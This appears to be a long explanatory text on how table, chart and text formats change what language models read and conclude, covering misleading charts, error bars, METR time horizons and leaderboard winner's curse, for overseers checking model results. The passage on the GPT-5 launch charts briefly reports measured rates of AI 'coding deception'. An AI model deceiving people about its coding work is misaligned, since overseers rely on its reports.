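Before a model can judge a risk, it often has to find the relevant numbers in a file or a chart. Suppose the 1,080 transcripts that the monitor flagged came from three kinds of work, and reviewers have since counted how many of each were harmful. A program could pass the results to a model as comma-separated values (CSV):

```
task,flagged,harmful
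coding,320,24
browsing,150,30
email,610,36
```

It could use JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs:

```
[{"task": "coding", "flagged": 320, "harmful": 24},
 {"task": "browsing", "flagged": 150, "harmful": 30},
 {"task": "email", "flagged": 610, "harmful": 36}]
```

It could use Markdown, a simple markup language that chatbots often write in:

```
| task     | flagged | harmful |
|----------|---------|---------|
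| coding   | 320     | 24      |
| browsing | 150     | 30      |
| email    | 610     | 36      |
```

Or it could use sentences:

```
For coding, the monitor flagged 320 transcripts, of which 24 were harmful.
For browsing, it flagged 150, of which 30 were harmful.
For email, it flagged 610, of which 36 were harmful.
```

To look up the number of harmful browsing transcripts in the CSV, a model has to find the line that starts with "browsing", work out from the header that "harmful" is the third column, and take the third value. Markdown requires the same steps. In JSON and in the sentences, the label is next to the number, so the model doesn't need to count columns. But JSON makes a long table much longer because it repeats every column name in every row. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) reports that JSON helped models look up single values but made them worse at calculations that go through several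 rows in order.

With a bar chart, the model instead has to match a color in the legend to "harmful", find the bar of that color above "browsing", and compare its top with the axis. If the axis runs to 700 to fit the email count, the bar for 30 is very short. Misreading it by 10 would change the calculated share of flagged browsing transcripts that are harmful from 20% to about 13% or 27%. Unless the chart also prints the values, nobody can recover the exact counts from it, so it is not informationally equivalent to the table.

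### The same row in different text formats

In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang and colleagues asked seven models to classify 3,481 rows from ten datasets. The original request described the columns and then listed the values without names, such as "[21.0, 3.0, 750.0, 70.0]", so the model had to match values to names by position. The sentence version gave each value with its name, as in "The Recency is 21.0."

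The first four models in this table return a probability for each option, and the other three write their answers as text. Clef and Kev-27B are versions of Qwen3.8-27B that their developers trained to return probabilities. The score is macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives rare classes as much weight as common ones.

| Model | Flips when re-sent | Flips with sentences | Score with bare list | Score with sentences |
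|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 4.7% | 14.1% | 52.1 | 56.2 |
| Clef | 1.6% | 14.3% | 58.4 | 60.5 |
| Kev-27B | 0.6% | 14.4% | 55.2 | 56.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.0% | 17.9% | 61.2 | 65.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.3% | 17.5% | 62.5 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.1% | 18.4% | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.4% | 19.0% | 44.0 | 48.5 |

For six of the models, the share of answers that flipped was 9 to 19 percentage points higher when the researchers presented the data as sentences than when they re-sent the original request. For GPT-6 Luna the difference was only about 4 points, but flip rates can hide an effect of format when a model's answers are noisy. Luna's score rose by 3.7 points with sentences and by only 0.5 with the re-sent request, so the format probably did matter.

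Sentences raised all seven scores, though Kev-27B gained only one point, hardly more than the 0.7 points its score moved on re-sending. Prose itself was probably not the reason, because JSON also raised all seven scores, by similar amounts for most models. Both formats put each name next to its value. A Markdown table, which puts the names on a separate line, helped six of the seven models less than sentences did. The names clearly matter, because removing them cut the scores by 5 to 14 points.

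The models were less sensitive to format when they had to check a claim against a whole table. The original tables had a header line and a "#" between cells. Changing them to CSV flipped between 2.7% and 9.2% of the verdicts for the six steadier models, and moved no score by more than about one point. GPT-6 Luna flipped 14.8% of its verdicts, but it also flipped 13.5% when the same input was re-sent. Turning the table on its side, so that each line held a column instead of a row, lowered every model's score by 1.6 to 8.1 points, perhaps because the facts about one item were now scattered over many lines. GPT-6 Luna had the largest drop, but its score also fell by 3.4 points on re-sending.

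Different rewrites flip different answers, so more answers change as more rewrites are tried. Across four changes of format and two of column order, between 32% and 43% of each model's row classifications changed at least once. The flips were concentrated among borderline cases. For models that return probabilities, Zhang and colleagues could predict the flip rates by assuming that a rewrite shifts the gap between the top two options by a small random amount, which reverses the decision only when the gap is small.

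A returned probability is a good indicator of which decisions depend on the format. In the quarter of rows where Clef gave its choice the highest probability, only 1.4% of choices changed under any rewrite of the table. In the quarter where Qwen3.8-27B stated the highest confidence in its own words or figures, 23.4% changed. Someone using Clef to screen records could therefore ask again in other formats only about the records where its probability is low. For the models that return probabilities, re-asking about the least confident quarter of rows in four other formats gave 79–89% of the improvement from re-asking about all rows. Most of the improvement came from no longer using the bare list.

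Other comparisons of text formats have found small differences in average accuracy. *LTEM* (2026) tested five models on questions about tables in six formats. On average, the models answered 80.8% correctly with CSV and 77.7% with LaTeX, a typesetting language. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) compared two formats in 11 systems that search long documents for answers. Seven did better with HTML, the markup language of web pages, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with a form of Markdown. Zhang and colleagues review research on prompt formatting from 2024 and earlier, which had already shown that models' answers change with the layout of a table and the wording of a prompt.

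### Text tables and pictures of tables

A model may also receive a table as an image, such as a screenshot or a scanned page. Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TABVERSE*, wrote 629 tables in HTML, LaTeX and Markdown and made a picture of each version. Models then answered 700 questions about them. These are the shares of exactly correct answers for some of the models that accept both text and images:

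| Model | HTML text | Picture of the HTML table |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.7% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4% | 54.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50.3% | 38.9% |
| InternVL3.5 30B | 45.9% | 47.9% |
| SmolVLM2 | 21.6% | 29.7% |

Text had no consistent advantage for answering questions. The scores are low partly because half of the questions were chosen from those that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had mostly got wrong from pictures. Answers with the right content in the wrong form also counted as errors.

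Text had a clearer advantage on questions about the table's structure, such as how many rows it had or what a particular row contained. Given a picture of the table, even GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash retrieved the contents of a numbered row less than 6% of the time. Some structural errors were misunderstandings about numbering. When the prompt said that the header didn't count and that numbering started at zero, GPT-5.2's accuracy at finding the first cell rose by 84 percentage points and Gemini's by 95. Without that instruction, the models may have read the table correctly but counted the header as the first row.

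Two other studies found that models did better with pictures of tables than with text. *Table Understanding and (Multimodal) LLMs* (Borisova, Barth and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,017 tables from papers, Wikipedia and financial reports. Average scores were 1–13% higher for pictures than for text, while the four text formats differed by at most about 4%. But the text averages included models that couldn't accept images, so the gap may partly reflect differences between models. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) compressed each picture to 64 tokens, the units in which a model processes its input. Qwen 3.5-9B then scored 8.5 points higher on questions about long financial documents than it did with Markdown. The compressed version also included a step that identified the relevant tables, which may have helped.

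### Tables and charts of the same results

A picture of a table contains every number as text, while a chart turns the numbers into lengths, heights or positions. Ho, Wu and colleagues (*Format Matters*, 2025) tested whether charts make it harder for models to check claims. They gave 12 open models claims about experimental results, with the evidence in either a text table or a chart, and asked whether the evidence supported each claim.

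One set of 162 claims came from computer science papers. The researchers drew four charts for each table, using colored bars, patterned bars, lines, and bars with the methods and metrics swapped. Eleven of the 12 models did better on average with the tables than with the charts, and the other did about equally well. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, scored 86.3 with tables and 68.5 with charts. Every model did better with both formats than with the chart alone, but some did worse with both than with the table alone. LLaVA-v1.6-34B fell from 56.7 with the table to 37.1 with both.

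The other set started with existing charts, from which the researchers recovered the tables. Again 11 of the 12 models did better with tables, but the gaps were often smaller. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, scored 92.1 with tables and 90.1 with charts. The gaps may be smaller because annotators who could see both the chart and the table wrote the claims in this set, while the claims in the first set came from authors writing about tables. A claim about a difference of 0.3 points is easy to check in a table but may be impossible to check on a chart that wasn't designed to show it.

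In a small comparison, people did about as well with charts as with tables. Two master's students judged 50 claims from the first set and scored 94.0 with tables and 96.0 with charts, a difference of about one claim. Their scores suggest that the charts contained enough information to check most claims, and that the models scored lower with charts mainly because they had trouble reading them. However, all 12 models are well behind current ones.

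### The same spectrum in six forms

More recent models read charts better, but their answers still depend on the form of the data. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Do Multimodal Models Decide Consistently on Equivalent Optical Spectra?*, used measurements of how much light materials transmit or absorb at different wavelengths. They presented each spectrum as four tables and two plots. Three tables listed wavelengths (in nanometers, in micrometers and in scientific notation), and the fourth listed photon energies. One plot used wavelength and the other used energy. A typical question asked which of two spectra had its lowest point at a longer wavelength. Each table contained enough information to answer the questions, since a simple program answered all of them correctly from any of the tables.

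Photon energy in electronvolts is

$$E=\frac{1239.84}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength in nanometers. A longer wavelength therefore means a lower energy, and a model that reads an energy table correctly can still give the wrong answer if it forgets to reverse the direction.

Changing only how the wavelengths were written usually moved accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, but switching from wavelengths to energies in tables of gold-nanoparticle spectra cut Jev's accuracy by 41 points. On questions that compared two of these spectra, Jev was right only 28% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. When the questions asked about photon energy and the table stayed the same, its accuracy rose to 77%, so Jev had probably found the right values and reversed the comparison. But rewording the questions this way lowered the accuracy of d3-nano, a small model that returns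 probabilities, from 59% to 34%. Both results come from only 16 original questions.

Row order also affected accuracy. The energy tables ran from low to high energy, the reverse of the order in the wavelength tables. When Wang and colleagues reordered the energy tables to match, Jev's accuracy on the gold comparisons rose from 50% to 83%, counting both wordings of the question. On another set of questions, the same change made Jev less accurate.

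Plots helped some versions of GPT-6 Luna and hurt others. On silicon spectra, the version that returns probabilities was 15 points more accurate with a wavelength plot than with the nanometer table, while the version that writes text without reasoning was 10 points less accurate. When it reasoned briefly before answering, GPT-6 Luna got 95% right with tables and 93% with plots.

Format also affected whether GPT-6 Luna noticed missing data. Wang and colleagues cut the lowest point out of the middle of some spectra and offered "cannot be determined" as an answer. With a little reasoning, GPT-6 Luna chose that answer for all 16 nanometer tables, none of the 16 energy tables and at most 19% of the plots. An overseer who finds that a model reliably reports gaps in tables can't assume it will report them in charts, where they look obvious to a person.

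### Agreement and shared errors

It is tempting to ask a model the same question in several formats and trust the answer if it stays the same. Wang and colleagues measured how often this happened across all six forms of the silicon spectra. Their questions covered four kinds of task:

| Model | Same answer in all six | Same wrong answer | Right in all six | Right in all six if errors were unrelated |
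|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, low reasoning | 78% | 0% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 45% | 9% | 36% | 15% |
| d3-nano | 37% | 12% | 25% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 31% | 4% | 27% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 31% | 15% | 16% | 1% |

Consistent answers can still be wrong, as nearly half of Qwen3.5-2B's were. One cause was a tendency to choose whichever spectrum came first. The first spectrum was the right choice in half of the comparison questions, so a model that always chose it would be perfectly consistent but right only half the time. GPT-6 Luna Decisions chose the first spectrum in 82% of the silicon comparisons that used tables.

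Agreement also rises with accuracy, even if the model handles each format separately. If a model has probability $p_r$ of being right in format $r$, and its errors in different formats are unrelated, the chance that it is right in all six is

$$\prod_{r=1}^{6}p_r$$

If a model is right 95% of the time in each of six formats and its errors are independent, it will be right in all six about 74% of the time ($0.95^6$). GPT-6 Luna with low reasoning was right in all six 78% of the time, close to the 73% that Wang and colleagues calculated from its actual accuracy on each kind of task. Its high agreement across formats is therefore mostly a result of its high accuracy.

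For the other models, the share of questions answered correctly in all six forms was well above what we would expect if errors in the different forms were unrelated. Their errors tended to fall on the same questions, which may have been harder. Asking a model again in another format gives less new evidence than asking a separate source, because the same model habits and the same question difficulty affect both answers.

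### Whether evidence corrects a false statement

Sometimes a model can read a chart but doesn't use it to correct an error. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) began a model's reasoning with one false sentence, such as one that gave the wrong value for a bar in the chart, and let the model continue with the evidence still available. They tested ten open models with the evidence as an image and as text. For charts, the text version was the data table in Markdown. The comparison included only questions that a model could answer in both formats without the false sentence.

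| Evidence | Correct despite the false sentence: image | Correct despite the false sentence: text |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 50% | 86% |
| Charts | 69% | 79% |
| Math problems | 78% | 87% |

The models could read the relevant fact in either format, so the gap reflects how well they used it to correct the error. When a sentence with no factual content was inserted in the same place, 96% of the chart answers stayed correct, so the insertion alone wasn't the problem. The benefit of text over charts varied widely. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 57% with charts to 96% with tables, but Qwen3.6-35B fell from 79% to 70%.

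A model that misreads a bar early in a long review may therefore be more likely to keep the error if it has only the chart. But the researchers wrote the false sentences themselves, and models might respond differently to their own mistakes.

Images can influence a model more than text does. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models a passage that contradicted what the models had learned in training, either as text or as a picture of the text. The researchers counted how often a model gave the passage's answer three times in a row. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 2.5 times as often with the picture. GPT-4o followed the picture more often on that dataset but the text more often on another, and most of the open models showed only small differences. The pictures contained words instead of bars or objects, which may partly explain why the results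 differ from those of Lyu and colleagues.

### Answering a question and pointing to the evidence

An overseer who wants to check a model's answer needs to know which numbers it came from. Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *VITAB-A*, tested four small models on answering questions about tables and, separately, on finding the cells that supported an answer. For the second task, the model received the correct answer and had to give coordinates such as B3. The averages over three styles of prompt were:

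| Format | Correct answers | Correct supporting cells |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 55.2% | 0.9% |
| Markdown | 55.1% | 25.6% |
| Picture | 48.7% | 33.9% |

JSON was as good as Markdown for answering questions but almost useless for finding cells. Pictures led to the worst answers but were the best format for finding cells. Alqurnawi and colleagues suggest that a picture preserves the layout of rows and columns, which a model has to reconstruct from JSON. The model can still answer a question from JSON by matching labels to values, without knowing where they are in the grid.

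The near-zero result for JSON may exaggerate the problem. In the monitor's table, the count of 30 harmful browsing transcripts is in cell C3 if the header counts as row 1, but in C2 if it doesn't. A model that used a different convention from the answer key would get nearly every cell wrong, even if it had found the right number. With JSON, the models named the right row only 6% of the time and the right column 26% of the time, which would fit a consistent offset in row numbering. The study didn't test this explanation, or references by name such as "the harmful count for browsing", which would avoid the numbering problem and be easier for a person to check.

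### From reading errors to probability judgments

Most of these experiments measure reading or classification. In *TABVERSE*, *Format Matters*, the spectra study, and the questions in *VITAB-A* and *Seeing Is Not Checking*, the input contains the answer or enough data to work it out. The row classifications are closer to probability judgments. A few facts about a person or thing rarely determine its class, so the model has to choose the more likely one. Zhang and colleagues scored those choices but didn't measure whether the model's probabilities were more accurate in one format than another.

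Reading errors can still lead to bad probability judgments. If a model divides the browsing table's 30 harmful transcripts by the 610 flagged emails instead of the 150 flagged browsing transcripts, it will estimate a harm rate of 4.9% instead of 20%. The size of the error depends on which cell the model misreads, so the average error in the resulting probabilities can't be worked out from a ten-point drop in reading accuracy. A model that reads every cell correctly can also misjudge a risk, for instance by ignoring the base rate. A direct test would need to present cases with known probabilities, such as the memos of Dai and colleagues, in several formats.

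*VITAB-A* measured stated confidence by asking each model, after it had chosen its cells, how certain it was that the choice was right. The researchers converted the six possible answers, from "very certain" to "very uncertain", to percentages. Average confidence was 81% for pictures, 65% for Markdown and 49% for JSON. The models' accuracy at finding cells followed the same order, but confidence exceeded accuracy by about 40 points or more in every format. With one style of prompt, Gemma 3 was 100% confident in its choices from JSON and right 0.6% of the time. These figures don't isolate the effect of format on confidence, because a model could choose different cells in each format and so be judging a different answer.

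*UniJev* (2026) also reports different calibration for images and text. For one model that returns probabilities, about half the predictions on image questions had confidence between 90% and 95%, and nearly all of those were right. On text questions, the few predictions with confidence above 95% were right only 70% of the time. The model was underconfident on images and overconfident on text. But the report doesn't establish that the questions were the same in both formats, so harder text questions could explain the difference.

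## Misdrawn charts, error bars and headline figures

A bar chart represents each number by a length. If every bar starts at zero, a value twice as large gets a bar twice as long. If the axis starts at some higher value $b$ instead, the ratio between the bars for two values $y_1$ and $y_2$ becomes

$$\frac{y_2-b}{y_1-b}$$

Suppose a bar chart compares two models that solve 69.1% and 74.9% of a set of tasks. If the axis starts at zero, the second bar is 8% longer than the first. If it starts at 60%, the second bar is 64% longer, and if it starts at 65%, the second bar is 2.4 times as long. All three charts are labeled correctly, so a reader who checks the axis can undo the distortion.

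Starting the axis at zero can also hide a difference that matters. The bars for two models that refuse 99.0% and 99.9% of harmful requests would look almost identical, although the first model complies ten times as often. A chart of compliance rates, also starting at zero, would make the difference obvious.

### The GPT-5 launch charts

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream in August 2025, some of the bars in its charts didn't match their labels. One chart showed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess*, the labels showed 74.9% for GPT-5, 69.1% for the older model o3 and 30.8% for GPT-4o, but the bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height. FlowingData, a website about data visualization, noticed that a bar labeled 52.8% was taller than the one labeled 69.1%. The chart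 made GPT-5 look far ahead of o3, though their scores differed by only 5.8 percentage points.

Another chart showed rates of "coding deception". GPT-5's label was 50.0% and o3's was 47.4%, but o3's bar was about three times as tall. OpenAI later corrected GPT-5's rate to 16.5%. Since 47.4 is about 2.9 times 16.5, the bars had been roughly right and GPT-5's label wrong. In the SWE-bench chart, the labels were right and OpenAI corrected the bars. An overseer who notices a mismatch can tell that the chart contains a mistake, but needs the underlying results to know whether the bar or the number is wrong.

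When OpenAI corrected the SWE-bench chart, it added a note that the scores covered 477 of the 500 tasks. PC Gamer reports that some observers wondered whether the company had left out inconvenient tasks, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 74.5%, just below GPT-5's 74.9%. GPT-5's score amounts to about 357 successes on 477 tasks. If it had failed all 23 missing tasks, it would have scored about 71.5% on the full set, and if it had solved them all, about 76.1%. The published figures therefore don't show whether GPT-5 would have beaten Claude Opus 4.1 on the full test.

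### Models and people reading distorted charts

Language models that accept images can also misread distorted charts. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024 on 143 misleading charts with 17 kinds of distortion, such as cut axes, reversed axes and 3D effects. On average, the models answered 26.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 25.6% for random guessing. They scored about 24 percentage points higher on a separate set of charts that were not misleading.

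Two of the chart collections, CALVI and CHARTOM, were originally tests for people, so human results exist for them too:

| Collection | People, honest charts | People, misleading charts | Models, honest charts | Models, misleading charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALVI | 80% | 39% | 52% | 24% |
| CHARTOM | 89% | 49% | 48% | 22% |

People scored about 40 points lower on misleading charts, and models scored 26 to 28 points lower. The models had lower scores to begin with, which left little room for a larger drop, so their smaller drop doesn't mean that they are harder to mislead.

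People and models also struggled with different distortions. When charts misused areas to show values, people got 91.5% of the questions right, but models got only 7.4%. When charts had two vertical axes on different scales, people got 16.1% right and models got 35.5%. So a developer who finds that people can read a chart correctly can't assume that a model will, or the reverse.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals*, recorded which wrong answer each chart distortion suggests, because models can also answer wrongly for reasons unrelated to the distortion. They tested 16 models on 605 questions, and the best model got 48% right. GPT-4o got 35% right and chose the misleading answer 38% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. On average, the models chose the misleading answer 67% of the time when a chart's axes ran in an unusual direction.

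Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, isolated the effect of distortion more directly. They drew 800 pairs of charts, with the same data shown honestly in one and with a single distortion in the other. Ten models answered the same question about both charts on a seven-point scale. The researchers then calculated how much further from the correct answer the distortion moved each model:

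$$\text{Deception Score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(|M_i-G_i|-|O_i-G_i|\right)$$

Here $G_i$ is the correct answer, $O_i$ is the model's answer for the honest chart, and $M_i$ is its answer for the misleading one. A model that misreads both charts equally badly scores zero, so a low score does not prove that a model reads charts well.

Overall scores ranged from 0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.64 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Reversed axes had by far the largest effect, adding between 1.97 and 2.61 points of error for eight of the ten models. Cut axes added at most 0.66. The wording of the question may have inflated the result for reversed axes, because it asked about "the overall trend of the line", and a model that described the line as it appeared on the page would have been marked wrong.

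Tonglet and colleagues tested six ways to correct for misleading charts on three medium-sized models. In the most effective, the model extracted the chart's data as a table, and a text-only model then answered from the table alone. This raised accuracy on misleading charts by 15.4 to 19.6 points, but it lowered two models' accuracy on undistorted charts by up to 8.5 points because the extracted tables contained errors. Using the table to redraw the chart with standard software helped two of the models, though by less, and caused no significant loss on undistorted charts. Warning the model about the distortion was less effective, as was supplying the table alongside the original chart.

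Mahbub and colleagues had more success with a two-step method that keeps the chart as an input. The model first extracts the data and a description of the axes, then answers using that description and the chart. This lowered the Deception Score of eight of the ten models and roughly halved GPT-4o's, from 0.502 to 0.255. The score rose slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sometimes reported a reversed axis in the first step but did not account for it in the second.

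Both remedies depend on accurate extraction, which depends on how the axis is labeled. *Assessing Y-Axis Influence* (Song, Efat and Tavanapong, 2026) measured extraction error in units of one-fifth of the gap between labeled ticks. GPT-4o's values were off by an average of 3.4 units when the numbers on the axis had one digit and 13.1 when they had ten. Gemini 2.0 Flash was off by less than one unit in both cases.

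A model can read a chart's values correctly and still give a wrong answer. In *Do MLLMs See What We See?*, Duan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, about correctly drawn charts, and 309 of the 1,060 answers were wrong. In one type of error, the model read two values correctly, such as 79 and 60, but concluded that the first was smaller. The newest models in all these experiments date from 2025, and current ones may do better. An overseer who wants a model's opinion on a developer's chart would still be wise to ask the developer for the table of values.

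### Two meanings of an error bar

An accurate chart can mislead people if they misunderstand its error bars. Some error bars show how precisely researchers know an average, and others show how much individual cases differ. For $n$ cases with average $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the two are roughly

$$\bar{x}\pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar{x}\pm 1.96\,s$$

A 95% confidence interval for the average gets narrower as researchers collect more cases. An outcome range, which covers about 95% of individual cases if they follow a bell curve, doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

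Suppose reviewers rate the harmfulness of 400 transcripts from each of two models on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages are 40 and 44, and both standard deviations are 20. The outcome ranges, which cover about 95% of each model's transcripts, are about 1 to 79 and 5 to 83. They overlap so much that a random transcript from the second model is more harmful than one from the first only about 56% of the time. But an overseer who sees only the confidence intervals for the averages, about 38 to 42 and 42 to 46, might think that the second model's transcripts are nearly always worse, because those intervals barely touch.

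Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results*, showed people the same results with either confidence intervals or outcome ranges. Those who saw confidence intervals were willing to pay more for a treatment and overestimated its effect. Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, found similar overestimates among medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Showing them both the uncertainty in the estimate and the variation in outcomes made their judgments more accurate.

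Other displays show possible outcomes as separate items. In a quantile dotplot with 50 dots, each dot represents a 2% probability, so people can estimate a risk by counting dots, much as they would count symbols in an icon grid. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes et al., 2018), people decided when to catch a bus. With 50-dot plots, their decisions earned 97% of the best possible payoff on average, five percentage points more than with no information about uncertainty.

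A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one possible result. Someone comparing two models could watch how often the second does worse than the first. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) found that people compared two or three uncertain quantities much more accurately with these animations than with error bars. For most questions about a single quantity, the formats worked about equally well.

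### METR's time horizon

One of the best-known charts of AI progress, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, plots each model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to complete it, so it measures difficulty.

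METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It estimates the lengths of the others. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its success rates:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the probability of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% time horizon is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon at 50% has a one-hour horizon at 80%.

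For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR gets such intervals by repeatedly drawing a random sample of its tasks and fitting the curve again. In an essay for METR, one of the main authors of the original time-horizon paper admits to having no idea whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The essay also corrects several common misreadings:

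- The horizon is not how long a model can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do.
- It doesn't apply to every kind of work. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.
- People can't safely delegate every task shorter than the horizon. Some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time.
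- Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that a model can take over, because the remaining failures may be harder to fix.
- A small lead over another model means little, although comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest.

"50%" is also easy to misunderstand. It is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who wants to give GPT-5 a particular two-hour task therefore needs to know what kind of task it is, and having GPT-5 try again after a failure may not help.

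The estimates became less certain as models approached the limit of the test. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test had few very long tasks and that METR had guessed their lengths more often than it had measured them.

Choices in the analysis also mattered more. In a post on modeling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that the 12-hour figure fell to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks, and to 9 hours when the analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Better performance led to a shorter horizon because the formula predicts almost no failures on very short tasks. A few such failures make the fitted curve slope more gently, and a gentler curve reaches 50% at a longer task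 length. Both lower figures are still within the published interval.

Changing the tasks also changed the estimates for the same models. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks, the estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra,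 can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The "working week" figure is therefore a poor guide to how well models do work that depends on judgment.

Equal steps on a chart of AI time horizons may not be equally hard to achieve. On a logarithmic axis, the distance from 3 to 30 minutes is the same as from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so the first jump was much easier than the second. A model that moves quickly through that range may have improved less than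 the chart suggests.

### Why the top score is usually too high

A leaderboard ranks models by their scores on a test. Each score depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the test, so the model in first place is likely to have been lucky as well as good, and its score is likely to overestimate its ability. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose ten models would each solve 75% of all tasks of some kind. On a test of 500 such tasks, each score has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 78% on average, even though the models are equally good. Real models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which makes the effect smaller.

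Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate the size of this effect by resampling. They draw a random set of tasks from the test, rank the models on it and compare the winner's score on that set with its score on the full test. They repeat this 5,000 times. The average difference, scaled to the size of the full test, is the amount to subtract from the top score.

In a February 2026 snapshot of 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, two tied for first place at 79.2%. The correction lowers both scores to 78.3%. Each leader came first in about 30% of the resampled rankings, and the third-place model came first in 26%. To show how uncertain a rank is, Xu and colleagues give the range of places that covers at least 80% of a model's resampled rankings. For both leaders, that range is first to sixth. Models whose ranges all share at least one place form a tier, and the top tier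 has 13 models.

The correction is often larger when the test has few tasks:

| Test | Tasks | Top score | Corrected | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 of 81 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 of 7 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 of 7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 of 173 |
| WildBench | 988 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 of 63 |

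Tau2 Telecom has few tasks but a clear winner, so luck had little influence on who came first. When several models are about equally good, the top score tends to overestimate the winner's ability, and halving that overestimate takes roughly four times as many tasks.

To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each of 14 tests in half, chose the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The correction reduced the winner's average error from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points. However, the size of a tier depends on the chosen level of certainty. Raising it from 80% to 99% expands the top tier on SWE-bench Verified from 13 models to 29. The method also can't correct for models that saw the test questions in training, or for developers who publish only their best results.

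Many new records beat the previous one by less than this kind of error. In 2025, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9 points that the correction removes from the current leaders. GPT-5 led Claude Opus 4.1 by only 0.4 points.

Selection can also make a model look safer than it is. If a company tests ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest harmful answers, that version's measured harm rate will on average be too low. Testing the chosen version on new requests avoids the problem, because those requests did not influence the choice.

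## How the form of the answer changes the probability a model reports

Besides leaderboard scores, which come from testing a model, an overseer may see probabilities the model itself gives, such as its confidence in an answer. These probabilities depend partly on how someone asks for them.

### Five ways to get a probability

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, give the example of a trivia question about which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. Suppose a model answers "Cleisthenes", which is correct. This table shows five ways to find out how confident it is, with invented results:

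| Form | Request to the model | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
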